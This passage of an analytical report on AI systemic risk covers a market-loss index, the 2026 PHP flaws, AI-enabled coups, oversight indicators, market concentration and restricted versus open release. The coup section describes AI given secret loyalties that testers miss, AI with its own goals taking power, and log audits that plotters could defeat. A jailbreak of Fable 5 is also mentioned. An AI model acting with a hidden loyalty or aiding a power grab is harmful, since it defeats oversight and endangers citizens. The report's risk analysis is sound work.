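Adoption is the share of investors using AI. Similarity is how closely their AI signals move together, from 0 to 1. Feedback is how strongly AI predictions change the prices that later models learn from. The paper's estimates, from US investment data for 2013 to 2024, are 0.70 for adoption, 0.60 for similarity and 0.28 for feedback, which give an index of about 0.12.

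All three estimates depend on strong assumptions. The paper infers adoption from the growing similarity of large investors' portfolios, although portfolios can converge for other reasons. It infers similarity from how closely the returns of AI-using investors match. The feedback estimate is the weakest, because the method cannot separate the effect of AI predictions from investors' ordinary learning.

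The index also leaves out part of the model behind it. In that model, extreme losses grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − *r*), where *r* = index / price impact

Price impact is how far a trade moves the price. The paper puts *r* between 0.15 and 0.35, so AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. With an index of 0.12, that range corresponds to a price impact between 0.34 and 0.78. A supervisor who knew only the index could not tell whether extreme losses would be 18% or 54% larger. Price impact also falls as adoption rises, so the danger grows faster than the index.

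Multiplying by feedback is a bigger problem for misuse. The 100 firms with a shared assistant don't influence one another, so their feedback and their index are both zero, even though they can all fail on the same day. A test for misuse should drop feedback and keep the other two factors, with similarity redefined as the share of users that one attack would work on. It would still need a separate estimate of how likely the attack is.

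### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports that in August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used an AI model to help find two critical flaws in PHP. An attacker could crash a site, read its memory or, in some setups, take over the server without logging in. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said the underlying flaws were decades old. Proving that attackers could exploit them had been at the limit of human researchers' ability until AI made it much easier.

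PHP's maintainers had few resources. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the team, one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, had known about the bug for two years without seeing it as urgent.

Details leaked before the planned announcement, and the maintainers rushed out fixes on 21 October. Amazon had recorded attack attempts on its decoy servers four days earlier. Nearly a week after the fixes, 32.5 million PHP services were running a vulnerable version and only 11.2 million had a fixed one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). The count relies on the version that each service reports, which can be wrong in either direction, and more than 60 million other services reported no version.

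This looked like the case of the 100 firms with one assistant, but at the scale of the internet. But by mid-November, after millions of attack attempts, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

This is largely because the servers were less alike than they seemed. Hinton (2026), in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*, cites Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer at the cyber insurer Coalition, as saying that an exploit tuned for one version and setup of PHP fails on another, and that vulnerable servers run dozens of different versions. Crashing a server is much easier than taking it over. For the same flaws, similarity can therefore be high for an outage and low for data theft, so an analyst needs a figure for each.

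Nobody planned that diversity as a defence. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the maintainers no longer supported. The variety of old versions protected their owners, but the lack of support made it harder for them to get a fix.

AI may also weaken this protection. Suppose that 1,000 vulnerable firms run 50 different versions, with 20 firms on each. An attacker who needs two weeks to adapt an exploit to each version can reach 60 firms in 50 days. If AI cuts that to one day per version, the attacker can reach all 1,000 in the same period, except those that have installed the fix by then. Hinton reports a claim that Wiz researchers have already used AI to do in a week exploit work that had once taken a top team months.

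*PHP2Shell shutdowns test cyber policy triggers* (Cueto, 2026) reports the view of Marsh Re, a reinsurance broker, that precautionary outages were driving the early losses. Britain's cyber security agency had urged organisations to consider taking systems offline if they could not fix them right away. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia all went offline, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own guidance. A stress test should therefore include the cost of switching off a shared system, even when no attacker gets in.

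The final bill could still be much larger. Henriques expects claims to trail attacks by weeks, because victims file them when the ransom note arrives, not when the break-in happens. Hinton also cites a Moody's figure that the median company it rates takes 87 days to fix half of its known flaws that attackers are exploiting. At that pace, many firms would still have unfixed PHP servers in mid-January 2027. Others may not know they have any. Howard (2026) reports in *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* that suppliers often build PHP into products that customers cannot fix themselves.

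### When the people in control are the danger

Insurers' methods don't help much if the attacker runs the AI company or the government. The most extreme case is a seizure of political power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), and Davidson discusses it at length in an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

People who want to seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to help or reveal the plan. If sufficiently capable AI did their work instead, a very small group might succeed even in an established democracy. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace staff with AI that obeys only that leader. An AI company's leaders could give its AI a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. Or a few insiders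 could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. If it needs 1,000 officials and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 90%. This calculation assumes that officials decide independently. Officials who fear the same leader may all keep quiet, so the need for many officials protects a country less than these figures imply.

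The Windows on Theory essay adds that current law was not written for what AI makes possible, such as identifying anonymous people on a huge scale. Legislatures and courts have also adopted AI more slowly than the executive, so they may be unable to keep up with a government that uses AI to act faster.

### Objections to the coup argument

One objection is that such outcomes are historically rare. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin rates a permanent global totalitarian state as low in plausibility, though moderate to high in severity, and thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely. Martin says the scores come from intuition. A coup in one country would also be much easier than taking control of the world. History is weaker evidence here than usual, because coups may have been rare partly because they required many willing people, and AI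 could remove that requirement.

Another objection is that AI can't yet replace an army. This is a good reason to think a coup by robot soldiers is not close, since the OECD's experts expect robots to improve much more slowly than software. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that a group uses AI for surveillance, hacking and propaganda while relying on existing security forces.

Plotters would also have to trust the AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would make it very easy for AI systems with goals of their own to take power, because the plotters would have too few people to control the systems. This risk should deter careful plotters, but it would make a reckless attempt more dangerous.

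Competition is perhaps the best protection. If five companies have equally good models, no group has sole access to the best one. How well this protection works depends on how far ahead the leader is, which an analyst can try to measure.

People who accept the danger disagree about the remedy. One idea is to train AI to refuse to take part in a power grab. The Windows on Theory essay, whose author works at Harvard and OpenAI, calls reliance on such refusals "doomed to fail". It argues that an AI system in a classified network sees too little of the outside world to know what its task is for, and that its users will press for versions that refuse less. It also argues that nobody voted to let AI decide when to leak state secrets. The essay recommends stronger oversight, with access to capable AI for watchdogs, the press and ordinary citizens.

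### Four indicators, and who can see them

Although nobody can estimate yearly losses from coups the way insurers do for hacking, analysts can measure how easily a few people could misuse the strongest systems without anyone stopping them. Four indicators would cover most of this, but outsiders can see little of any of them.

| Indicator | What to measure | Public data as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
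| Control of the strongest models | How many people can set them large tasks, how many can do so alone, and how many others would notice | Developers do not appear to publish these numbers |
| Gap between internal and public models | Months between staff first using a model and the public getting one as good | Partial: release dates are public, but the date of first internal use often is not |
| Power to remove safeguards | Who can run a version that refuses nothing or change its hidden instructions, and whether a second person must agree | Very little |
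| Outside audit | Whether an independent body can read usage logs and look for secret loyalties, and how often | Partial: some outside tests are public, but they mostly cover what models can do, not who uses them for what |

The first indicator needs three numbers because a short access list makes theft less likely but also leaves fewer witnesses. A developer should aim to have nobody who can start a large task alone and many people who would see one.

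The gap, like the open-weight lag, is easier to interpret as task length than as time. If task lengths double roughly every four months, as Trout and colleagues say, a six-month lead lets insiders give their model tasks almost three times as long as outsiders can. The Take-Off scenario has a six-month gap, but an analyst should also try twelve months, which makes the tasks eight times as long.

AI models without the usual filters already exist, and participants in the virus laboratory trial used them legitimately. Who can authorise such models matters most in classified work, where outsiders see the least and the Windows on Theory essay predicts the most pressure for models that refuse less.

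A model could pass every outside test for dangerous abilities and still help a minister identify journalists' sources. Detecting this requires access to logs. The essay suggests using an AI auditor, which could be allowed to read more secret material than a human inspector because an operator can erase its memory afterwards. If the audited model might have a secret loyalty, the auditor should probably run on a different developer's model.

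An analyst can turn the audit indicator into a pass-or-fail test. If inspectors read the logs every 90 days and take 30 days to finish, misuse that begins just after a reading could run for 120 days before anyone outside knows. The safeguard therefore fails in a scenario where the plotters have 100 days to rig an election. With weekly readings that take ten days, outsiders would know within 17 days, provided the plotters cannot edit the logs.

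Detecting misuse in time only helps if someone can act on it. In one of Martin's scenarios, Unchallengeable Monopoly, a dominant AI company manipulates the media and public opinion to avoid regulation. A government that depends on such a company for its own services may find the company hard to punish, even with the logs as evidence.

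## Measuring market power across the AI supply chain

A government's ability to punish a dominant AI company depends partly on whether it could manage without the company's products, which is a question of market power. Most published figures on market power are market shares, which are the easiest part to measure but can mislead.

### The index and its thresholds

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every supplier's market share, in percent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market whose four suppliers have shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%:

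30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 2,600

Squaring market shares gives large suppliers most of the weight. One firm with a 30% share adds 900 points, while thirty firms with 1% each add 30 points in total.

Dividing 10,000 by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. In the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000), ten equal widget makers produce an index of 1,000, and 10,000 divided by 1,000 is ten. The market with four unequal suppliers is equivalent to one with 3.8 equal firms.

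US competition authorities use the index to decide which mergers to examine closely. Since 2023 they have treated a score of 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything higher as highly concentrated. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500, so a market with five equal suppliers, which scores 2,000, was reclassified from moderately to highly concentrated in 2023. The 1,800 threshold appears to remain in force, since Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a legal review of the third quarter, still cites the 2023 guidelines.

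### From chatbots back to gallium

AI companies depend on a chain of separate markets, each with its own suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared those markets on the same scale, using figures from July 2026 or the latest available before then.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
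| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography machines, which print the circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
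| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 |

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the entire memory market. Shares of 57%, 22% and 21% respectively would give an index of exactly 4,174, and SK Hynix would account for more than three-quarters of it.

All these scores are minimums because Akimitsu leaves out the squared market shares of small suppliers when a source lumps them together. The packaging score, for example, is 90², or 8,100, but it would be 8,200 if one other firm did all the remaining work.

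Akimitsu's main conclusion is that public debate focuses on the least concentrated layer. Competition authorities also have little power over the most concentrated layers, because they cannot use a merger review to create a second maker of lithography machines or to make a foreign state share its refineries. Governments try to influence those layers with export controls and subsidies instead.

The pattern is convincing for the first six rows, which all measure concentration by firm. The gallium row measures it by country, and AI models measured that way would score over 5,000, higher than memory's score by firm. Part of the contrast between models and minerals therefore comes from switching from firms to countries.

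Concentration in cloud computing also varies by country. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each take 30–40% of UK customers' cloud spending, according to *Big tech market power holds us back*, a press release from the British think tank IPPR. Those two firms alone would contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points, so British buyers face a more concentrated market than the worldwide one, which scores 1,410.

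### Why the figures for models disagree

Published scores for AI models range from a few hundred to more than 5,000. The researchers behind them counted different things.

| Source | Period | HHI | Equal firms or countries | What the shares divide up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du | early 2023 to early 2026 | 4,558, falling to 2,086 | 2.2, rising to 4.8 | Estimated sales of AI models, by company |
| Akimitsu | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 | Use through one platform, by company |
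| Akimitsu | 2025 | about 490 | 20 | Leading models released, by developer |
| Akimitsu | 2023 to 2026 | 2,977, rising to 5,539 | 3.4, falling to 1.8 | Leading models released, by developer's country |
| Cen and colleagues | November 2022 to October 2026 | 0.036, or 360 on the usual scale | 27.6 | Publicly reported ties between companies |

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, studied the market for running language models, in which customers pay by the token (a short chunk of text). Without data on sales volumes, Du estimated market shares from proxies. OpenAI's estimated share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. OpenAI accounts for 4,225 (65²) of the 4,558 points in the 2023 concentration score, which is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. If OpenAI's true share had been 60%, the score would have been roughly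 600 points lower.

Du calls the latest score, 2,086, "moderately concentrated", which was correct under the 2010 guidelines. But every score in the series is above the 1,800 threshold set in 2023, so under the current rules the market has been highly concentrated throughout. Du also concludes that the market is correcting itself and that authorities have less reason to hurry, but only the downward trend in the scores now supports that argument.

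Akimitsu's score of 1,149 comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. No company had as much as a fifth of the traffic. But Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered OpenRouter as a data source for *Economies of Open Intelligence* and judged it unreliable. It has a limited range of models and users, and its figures favour models that customers cannot easily buy elsewhere. A hospital that buys directly from OpenAI does not appear in the data. The score probably makes the market look more open than it is for ordinary business customers.

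The same traffic gives a very different concentration score, about 5,400, when it is grouped by country. Chinese developers had about 66% of it and American developers 33%.

Akimitsu's published country series, which rises from 2,977 to 5,539, uses releases instead of traffic. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models and American ones released 68, which gives a score between 4,000 and 4,150. The rest of the rise depends on 23 models from the first seven months of 2026. Moving one of them from one country to the other could shift the score by about 300 points, and Akimitsu calls the 2026 figure provisional.

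The very low score comes from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract ties between organisations, such as investments and supply deals, from more than 13,000 public documents. A company's "share" is its share of the reported ties. The data on AI models include 1,204 companies, many of them customers and partners that sell no models, so each company tends to have a tiny share.

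The method also keeps the score low. If each tie counts once for each of the two companies, a monopolist that supplied everybody would hold only half the total, and its market would score about 0.25 out of 1. Cen and colleagues say that revenue shares would probably show more concentration. Their 0.036 is useful for comparing parts of their own network, such as models and computing hardware, which scores 0.054, but it should not be compared with the 1,800 threshold.

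They also conclude that concentration is rising, the opposite of Du's trend. They rely partly on the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality among all participants, from 0 (everyone equal) to 1. But they report that the equivalent number of equal firms has risen too, which means that the HHI has fallen. The two measures can easily move in opposite directions. A market split equally between two firms has an HHI of 5,000 and a Gini of 0. If eight tiny firms enter and take 10% between them, the HHI falls to about 4,060 while the Gini rises to 0.7. The Gini makes the market look much worse, even though customers have gained a few alternatives.

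In a stress test, the right measure of concentration depends on who could cut the customer off. A company that fears a price rise should measure concentration by firm, and a ministry that fears an export ban should measure it by country. Neither needs to worry much about open models it has already downloaded. Longpre and colleagues found that the largest source of recent open model downloads, with 16.4%, was a community group that repackages other developers' work and cannot withdraw it.

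The UK regulator's view of the market is more worrying than Akimitsu's scores. In 2024, Decision Marketing reported that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had found that six companies controlled the sector through more than 90 partnerships and investments. Six equal, independent firms would score 1,667, just below the US threshold for high concentration, but the CMA was concerned that these firms are not independent. If the six worked as three pairs, the market would behave more like one that scores 3,333, though the published index would not change.

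### Why a high score does not prove market power

Economists have warned for years against inferring market power from concentration alone. Akimitsu cites three of the best-known papers, all from 2019. Carl Shapiro points out that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, which is how competition should work. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton call for studies of individual industries instead of general inferences from market structure. Chad Syverson warns that conclusions also depend on how researchers define and measure market power.

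Measured market concentration depends heavily on where the analyst draws the market's boundary. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, officials calculate shares within a "relevant market", roughly the set of products that customers could switch between. Economists who have defined American markets differently have found opposite trends. Concentration rose nationally but fell locally from 1990 to 2014, and it fell in the median narrow product market between 1994 and 2019.

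A single market power score for AI models would be misleading because customers can switch between models for some jobs and not others. Dozens of models can summarise an email, while perhaps two or three can run a week-long software project.

Akimitsu argues that the supply-chain layers avoid this problem because there is no substitute for a step such as lithography. That holds for ASML's machines but is less clear for packaging, because the 90% figure covers one type and chip designers might accept a slower alternative if they had to. Akimitsu grants that even a supplier with a large share may be unable to raise prices if rivals can enter easily or the buyer is powerful.

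### Mark-ups, switching costs, entry and refusal to supply

A more direct sign of market power is the gap between a supplier's price and the cost of serving one more customer. Economists express it as the Lerner index:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price

The Lerner index measures market power as the gap between price and marginal cost, divided by price. A company that charges $15 for something that costs it $3 to provide scores 0.8. AI companies rarely publish their costs, so outsiders look for indirect evidence.

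Du found evidence of market power in the price of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In late 2024 OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its R1 model for $0.55, 96% less, and Du concludes that o1's high price had reflected market power rather than cost. This assumes that R1 was a fair substitute and that DeepSeek wasn't selling at a loss. The premium returned the next quarter, when OpenAI's o3 cost $10, about 23 times as much as the average non-reasoning model.

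Even a large mark-up may be harmless, because the company has to recover the cost of training. Falling prices can make a market look more competitive than it is. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, reports that prices for language models of a given quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, but notes that AI agents use far more tokens per task. If tokens cost a fifth as much but a task uses ten times as many, the task costs twice as much.

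Switching costs show how much a supplier could raise its price before customers leave. Suppose a customer pays *B* a year, would have to spend *S* to move to a rival that charges the old price, and plans *T* years ahead. Moving saves money only if the price rise is larger than

*S* / (*B* × *T*)

A clinic group that pays $200,000 a year for AI transcription, faces $300,000 in switching costs and plans three years ahead would accept a price rise of up to 50%, because the extra $100,000 a year would add up to the cost of switching. This calculation doesn't include the number of rivals, though having more of them may make switching cheaper.

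Polling by IPPR, which campaigns for stronger competition enforcement, suggests that switching costs are high in Britain. Among firms that rely on digital platforms, 68% said that leaving their main technology provider would be costly, disruptive or impossible, and half said they could operate normally for only a matter of days if they lost access to it. The questions covered technology providers in general, so the figures for AI alone may be lower. Those figures will probably rise as firms build AI agents into their accounts and customer records.

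New entrants limit the market power of existing suppliers. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also finds that the group of developers offering the best quality at a given price grew from two to eight in three years, and that most stay in the group for only a few months. This is the best evidence that the market for models is more competitive than Du's figure of 2,086 would suggest, although it covers only buyers who can switch whenever a better offer appears.

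Refusal to supply is the plainest sign of market power. According to Akimitsu, China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium in 2023. The next year it barred sales of both metals to the United States, and gallium became much more expensive outside China. A supplier's own government can also block sales. Cen and colleagues record that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, but could not be sure of getting them because the purchase depended on Nvidia being allowed to sell them in China.

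An AI model supplier can refuse customers less visibly by offering its best version only to those it chooses. The OECD warns that this could favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. Market shares would not reveal the practice, because the other customers would still be buying an inferior model from the same company.

### What economists and competition authorities conclude

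Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) gives the main economic argument for expecting concentration. In Akimitsu's summary, the market for foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) tends towards a few firms because of economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent. A firm with more users can spread the cost of training over more people. Du estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $340 million to train, which is $3.40 per user with 100 million users but $34 per user with 10 million.

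Du's data also show the limits of the argument. DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.4 million to train, about one sixty-third as much, mostly because its design needed far less computation. Models that are cheap to train weaken the leader's advantage as long as customers will accept a model slightly behind the best. The tendency that Korinek and Vipra describe should therefore be strongest for the most demanding work. Du's prices are consistent with this, since cheap models halve in price about every 13 months, while the most expensive ones show almost no steady price decline.

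The OECD describes the market for models as "highly oligopolistic" but says the leaders face strong pressure from better models. It expects the risks to competition to grow. Many of the largest companies also own cloud services and consumer software, which they can bundle with their models to make it harder for customers to switch. The OECD says harm to competition depends on how companies behave as well as on how concentrated the market is. It advises governments to monitor these markets in real time, because acting too early could slow innovation and acting too late could leave a dominant company impossible to dislodge.

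Competition authorities have blocked little despite many investigations. Cooley's *CMA Reports Signal Tighter Scrutiny of AI Model Markets* (2024) reports that in 2024 the CMA called AI expertise a key input that large technology companies can more easily attract, and said it would extend its cloud services inquiry to cover AI models. The CMA has since concluded that inquiry. Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI* reports that authorities' reviews of partnerships between AI developers and larger companies all ended in unconditional clearance.

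US agencies cleared or declined to challenge a series of large technology and AI deals in the first half of 2026, while signalling that they were watching deals in which a company hires a rival's staff and licenses its technology, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). The European Commission went further, imposing interim measures on Meta in its first abuse-of-dominance case centred on AI.

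These decisions do not show that market power is absent. A merger review assesses whether one deal would harm competition, and a government may be dangerously dependent on a supplier that has never merged with anyone. Britain's Council for Science and Technology raised that concern in October 2026, warning that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology (Cyprus Mail, *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty*, 2026). The council wants Britain to keep its access to the most advanced foreign systems and to explore a publicly governed model of its own.

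### Projecting market power along a path

Analysts can project these measures year by year, as they do for capability and adoption. The example below uses the Transformation Economy scenario, in which two US companies dominate by 2030. It starts with six suppliers holding shares of 34%, 17%, 17%, 13%, 10% and 9%. The shares for OpenAI and DeepSeek and the combined share of the top four (81%) match Du's figures, and the rest are invented. The shares change in equal steps to 45%, 40%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 3% by 2030. Switching costs, also assumed, rise from 30% to 150% of a customer's yearly bill as firms hand more work to AI agents.

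| Year | Two largest shares | HHI | Equal firms | Switching cost, share of yearly bill | Price rise a customer would accept over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 34% and 17% | 2,084 | 4.8 | 30% | 10% |
| 2027 | 37% and 23% | 2,304 | 4.3 | 60% | 20% |
| 2028 | 40% and 29% | 2,644 | 3.8 | 90% | 30% |
| 2029 | 42% and 34% | 3,104 | 3.2 | 120% | 40% |
| 2030 | 45% and 40% | 3,684 | 2.7 | 150% | 50% |

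The last column matters most to a customer, and it does not depend on the HHI. If governments required suppliers to use common formats and switching costs stayed at 30%, the acceptable price rise would stay at 10%, even with two dominant firms. If nothing held switching costs down, customers could face the 50% rise even with six equal suppliers.

The analyst should fill in the table separately for each important task. A health ministry might find eight usable suppliers for writing letters but only one for reading scans. The calculation should also include the scenario's open-weight lag, because a customer who can run an 18-month-old open model has a fallback of known quality.

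### Three shocks to apply

#### A merger

When two suppliers with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*. If the two firms with 17% each merged in 2026, it would rise by 578 points, above the 100 that triggers the US presumption. But in 2030 the leader could buy a rival with 1% of the market and raise the index by only 90 points, even if that rival published the best open model and so held down everybody's prices.

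The test should therefore also recalculate switching costs. Suppose that in 2028 a customer's main supplier buys its backup supplier. If moving to a third company costs 150% of the yearly bill instead of 90%, the price rise the customer would accept goes from 30% to 50%. A licensing deal or an exclusive partnership could have the same effect without changing any market share.

#### An export cut

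Akimitsu gives a rule for choosing between a price shock and a supply shock. If an input makes up a share *θ* of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about *θ*%. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost. If its share were 0.1%, tripling its price would add only 0.2%, so testing a price shock would be pointless, but losing the gallium altogether could stop production.

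If Chinese gallium exports stopped, a manufacturer that uses 100 kilograms a month, has 600 in stock and can still buy 20 a month elsewhere could keep producing for seven and a half months. Chinese producers make 99% of the world's primary gallium, so everyone else would be competing for about 9,000 kilograms a year. Akimitsu expects that plants which already refine aluminium ore could recover far more, without any new mine. They would first have to install the equipment, so the result of the test depends on whether they could do that before stocks ran out. Some other minerals would take much longer to replace, because building a new mine typically takes four to five years, even at a known deposit.

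A government could also stop its own companies from selling AI services abroad. In 2030, on the path above, a US ban would remove suppliers with 85% of the market. If the other four suppliers were all outside the United States, they would have to grow to nearly seven times their size to serve everyone.

#### A supplier failure

Losing the largest supplier is the simplest shock to calculate. The HHI gives only a rough idea of the damage, which depends on how much spare capacity the other suppliers have. For example, each might be able to serve 30% more customers at short notice.

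| Year | Market share of failed supplier | Share the others could absorb | Failed supplier's customers left without service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 34% | 19.8% | 42% |
| 2028 | 39.5% | 18.2% | 54% |
| 2030 | 45% | 16.5% | 63% |

The analyst can compare the result with how long customers can wait, which for half the firms in IPPR's survey is only days.

Backup suppliers may also depend on the company that failed. According to one of the ties that Cen and colleagues collected, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients need a larger one, so a client that used both companies would have less protection than it thought. Their map is useful for finding such links, but it covers only public information in English, and about 80% of the ties appear in just one document a month. An organisation should also ask its own suppliers which companies they depend on.

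A failure further up the chain would unfold more slowly. If TSMC's packaging plants closed, data centres could keep running on the chips they already had, but AI companies could add very little capacity. The 30% spare capacity assumed above would shrink month by month as demand grew, and if a model supplier then failed, more customers would lose service.

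## Testing both risks together under restricted, paid and open release

A customer that fears losing its AI supplier would like more suppliers. A developer can create them quickly by publishing its model's weights, which lets other companies run the model and sell access to it but also lets criminals run it.

A developer that wants to keep control of its model can choose restricted release, where only selected users get access, or paid release, where anyone can buy access and the developer monitors use.

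Defenders also need strong models, which complicates the choice of release. A bank that can't get the best model for finding security flaws may discover its own only after an attacker exploits them.

Open weights can also leave customers dependent on a few hardware suppliers. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly ninety times as much as a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's page on a site for Dell customers, lists one compatible machine, a server with Nvidia B300 chips. A hospital that runs its own copy no longer depends on Moonshot, but it still depends on Nvidia and on the few companies that make the memory for such chips.

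TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires some businesses that sell hosted access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Organisations that use it only internally don't need one. Counting every possible host as an independent supplier would therefore overstate competition.

Open models still give companies more choice. According to Fortune (2026), the coding start-up Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its own coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler work.

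### The dispute over access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for them. Several of the companies given early access already dominated cloud computing or AI chips.

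By 21 April several large US banks had access to Mythos while European and British banks were still waiting, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*. One source said security checks were causing the delay, which might last days or weeks.

The same day, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that misuse must be prevented and that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). Anthropic could not fully satisfy both demands, because every added user is another account that someone might steal or abuse.

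Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that in June the group was widened to add about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, which would join once they met Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The roughly 200 partners would be at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic could not safely open the model to everyone because, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse.

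The US government then barred foreign people and companies from using two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026). Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) dates the halt in access to mid-June. Anthropic believed the government acted because officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around safeguards, for Fable 5, which the company had kept from doing cybersecurity work.

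The order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had received Mythos only at the start of June. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the US companies Cisco and Dragos, kept their preview access. By 27 June Anthropic had clearance to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations, according to *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (Euronews, 2026).

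A European customer in this dispute depended on both a company and that company's government. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, responded by calling for access to the best foreign models and for more European ones. In July the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, said that the concentration of leading AI companies outside the EU created "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks". In the same report, covered in PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026), the board judged that frontier models would favour attackers in the short to medium term but would probably favour defenders eventually. That is an argument for both holding such models back for a while and giving them to European defenders first. In October, Khaleej Times still reported concerns that US banks would see new frontier models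 before European banks did.

The Europeans' complaint has some merit. If criminals get a similar model before an excluded bank has fixed its flaws, that bank becomes an easier target than its American rivals. A restricted release may therefore lower total harm but shift some of the remaining harm onto those excluded. The harm to excluded banks is easy to exaggerate, though, because Anthropic says the slow step is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, and finding more flaws is less useful to a bank that can't fix the ones it already knows about. Some of the partners also maintain software that excluded banks use, so their fixes protect those banks too.

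Anthropic has also described an expanded verification programme that would give many more organisations Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. An analyst should test this as a separate kind of release, because its risks would lie between those of access for a short list of partners and those of paid access for everyone.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Moonshot tried to make open release safer by modifying Kimi K3. British and American government testers examined the original model in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading US models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. It scored 32% on a test of exploit development, while The Decoder puts the average for the leading US models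 at about 76%.

These scores measure what the models can do, which may differ from the help a criminal gets. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, which are active in the versions the public can buy. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

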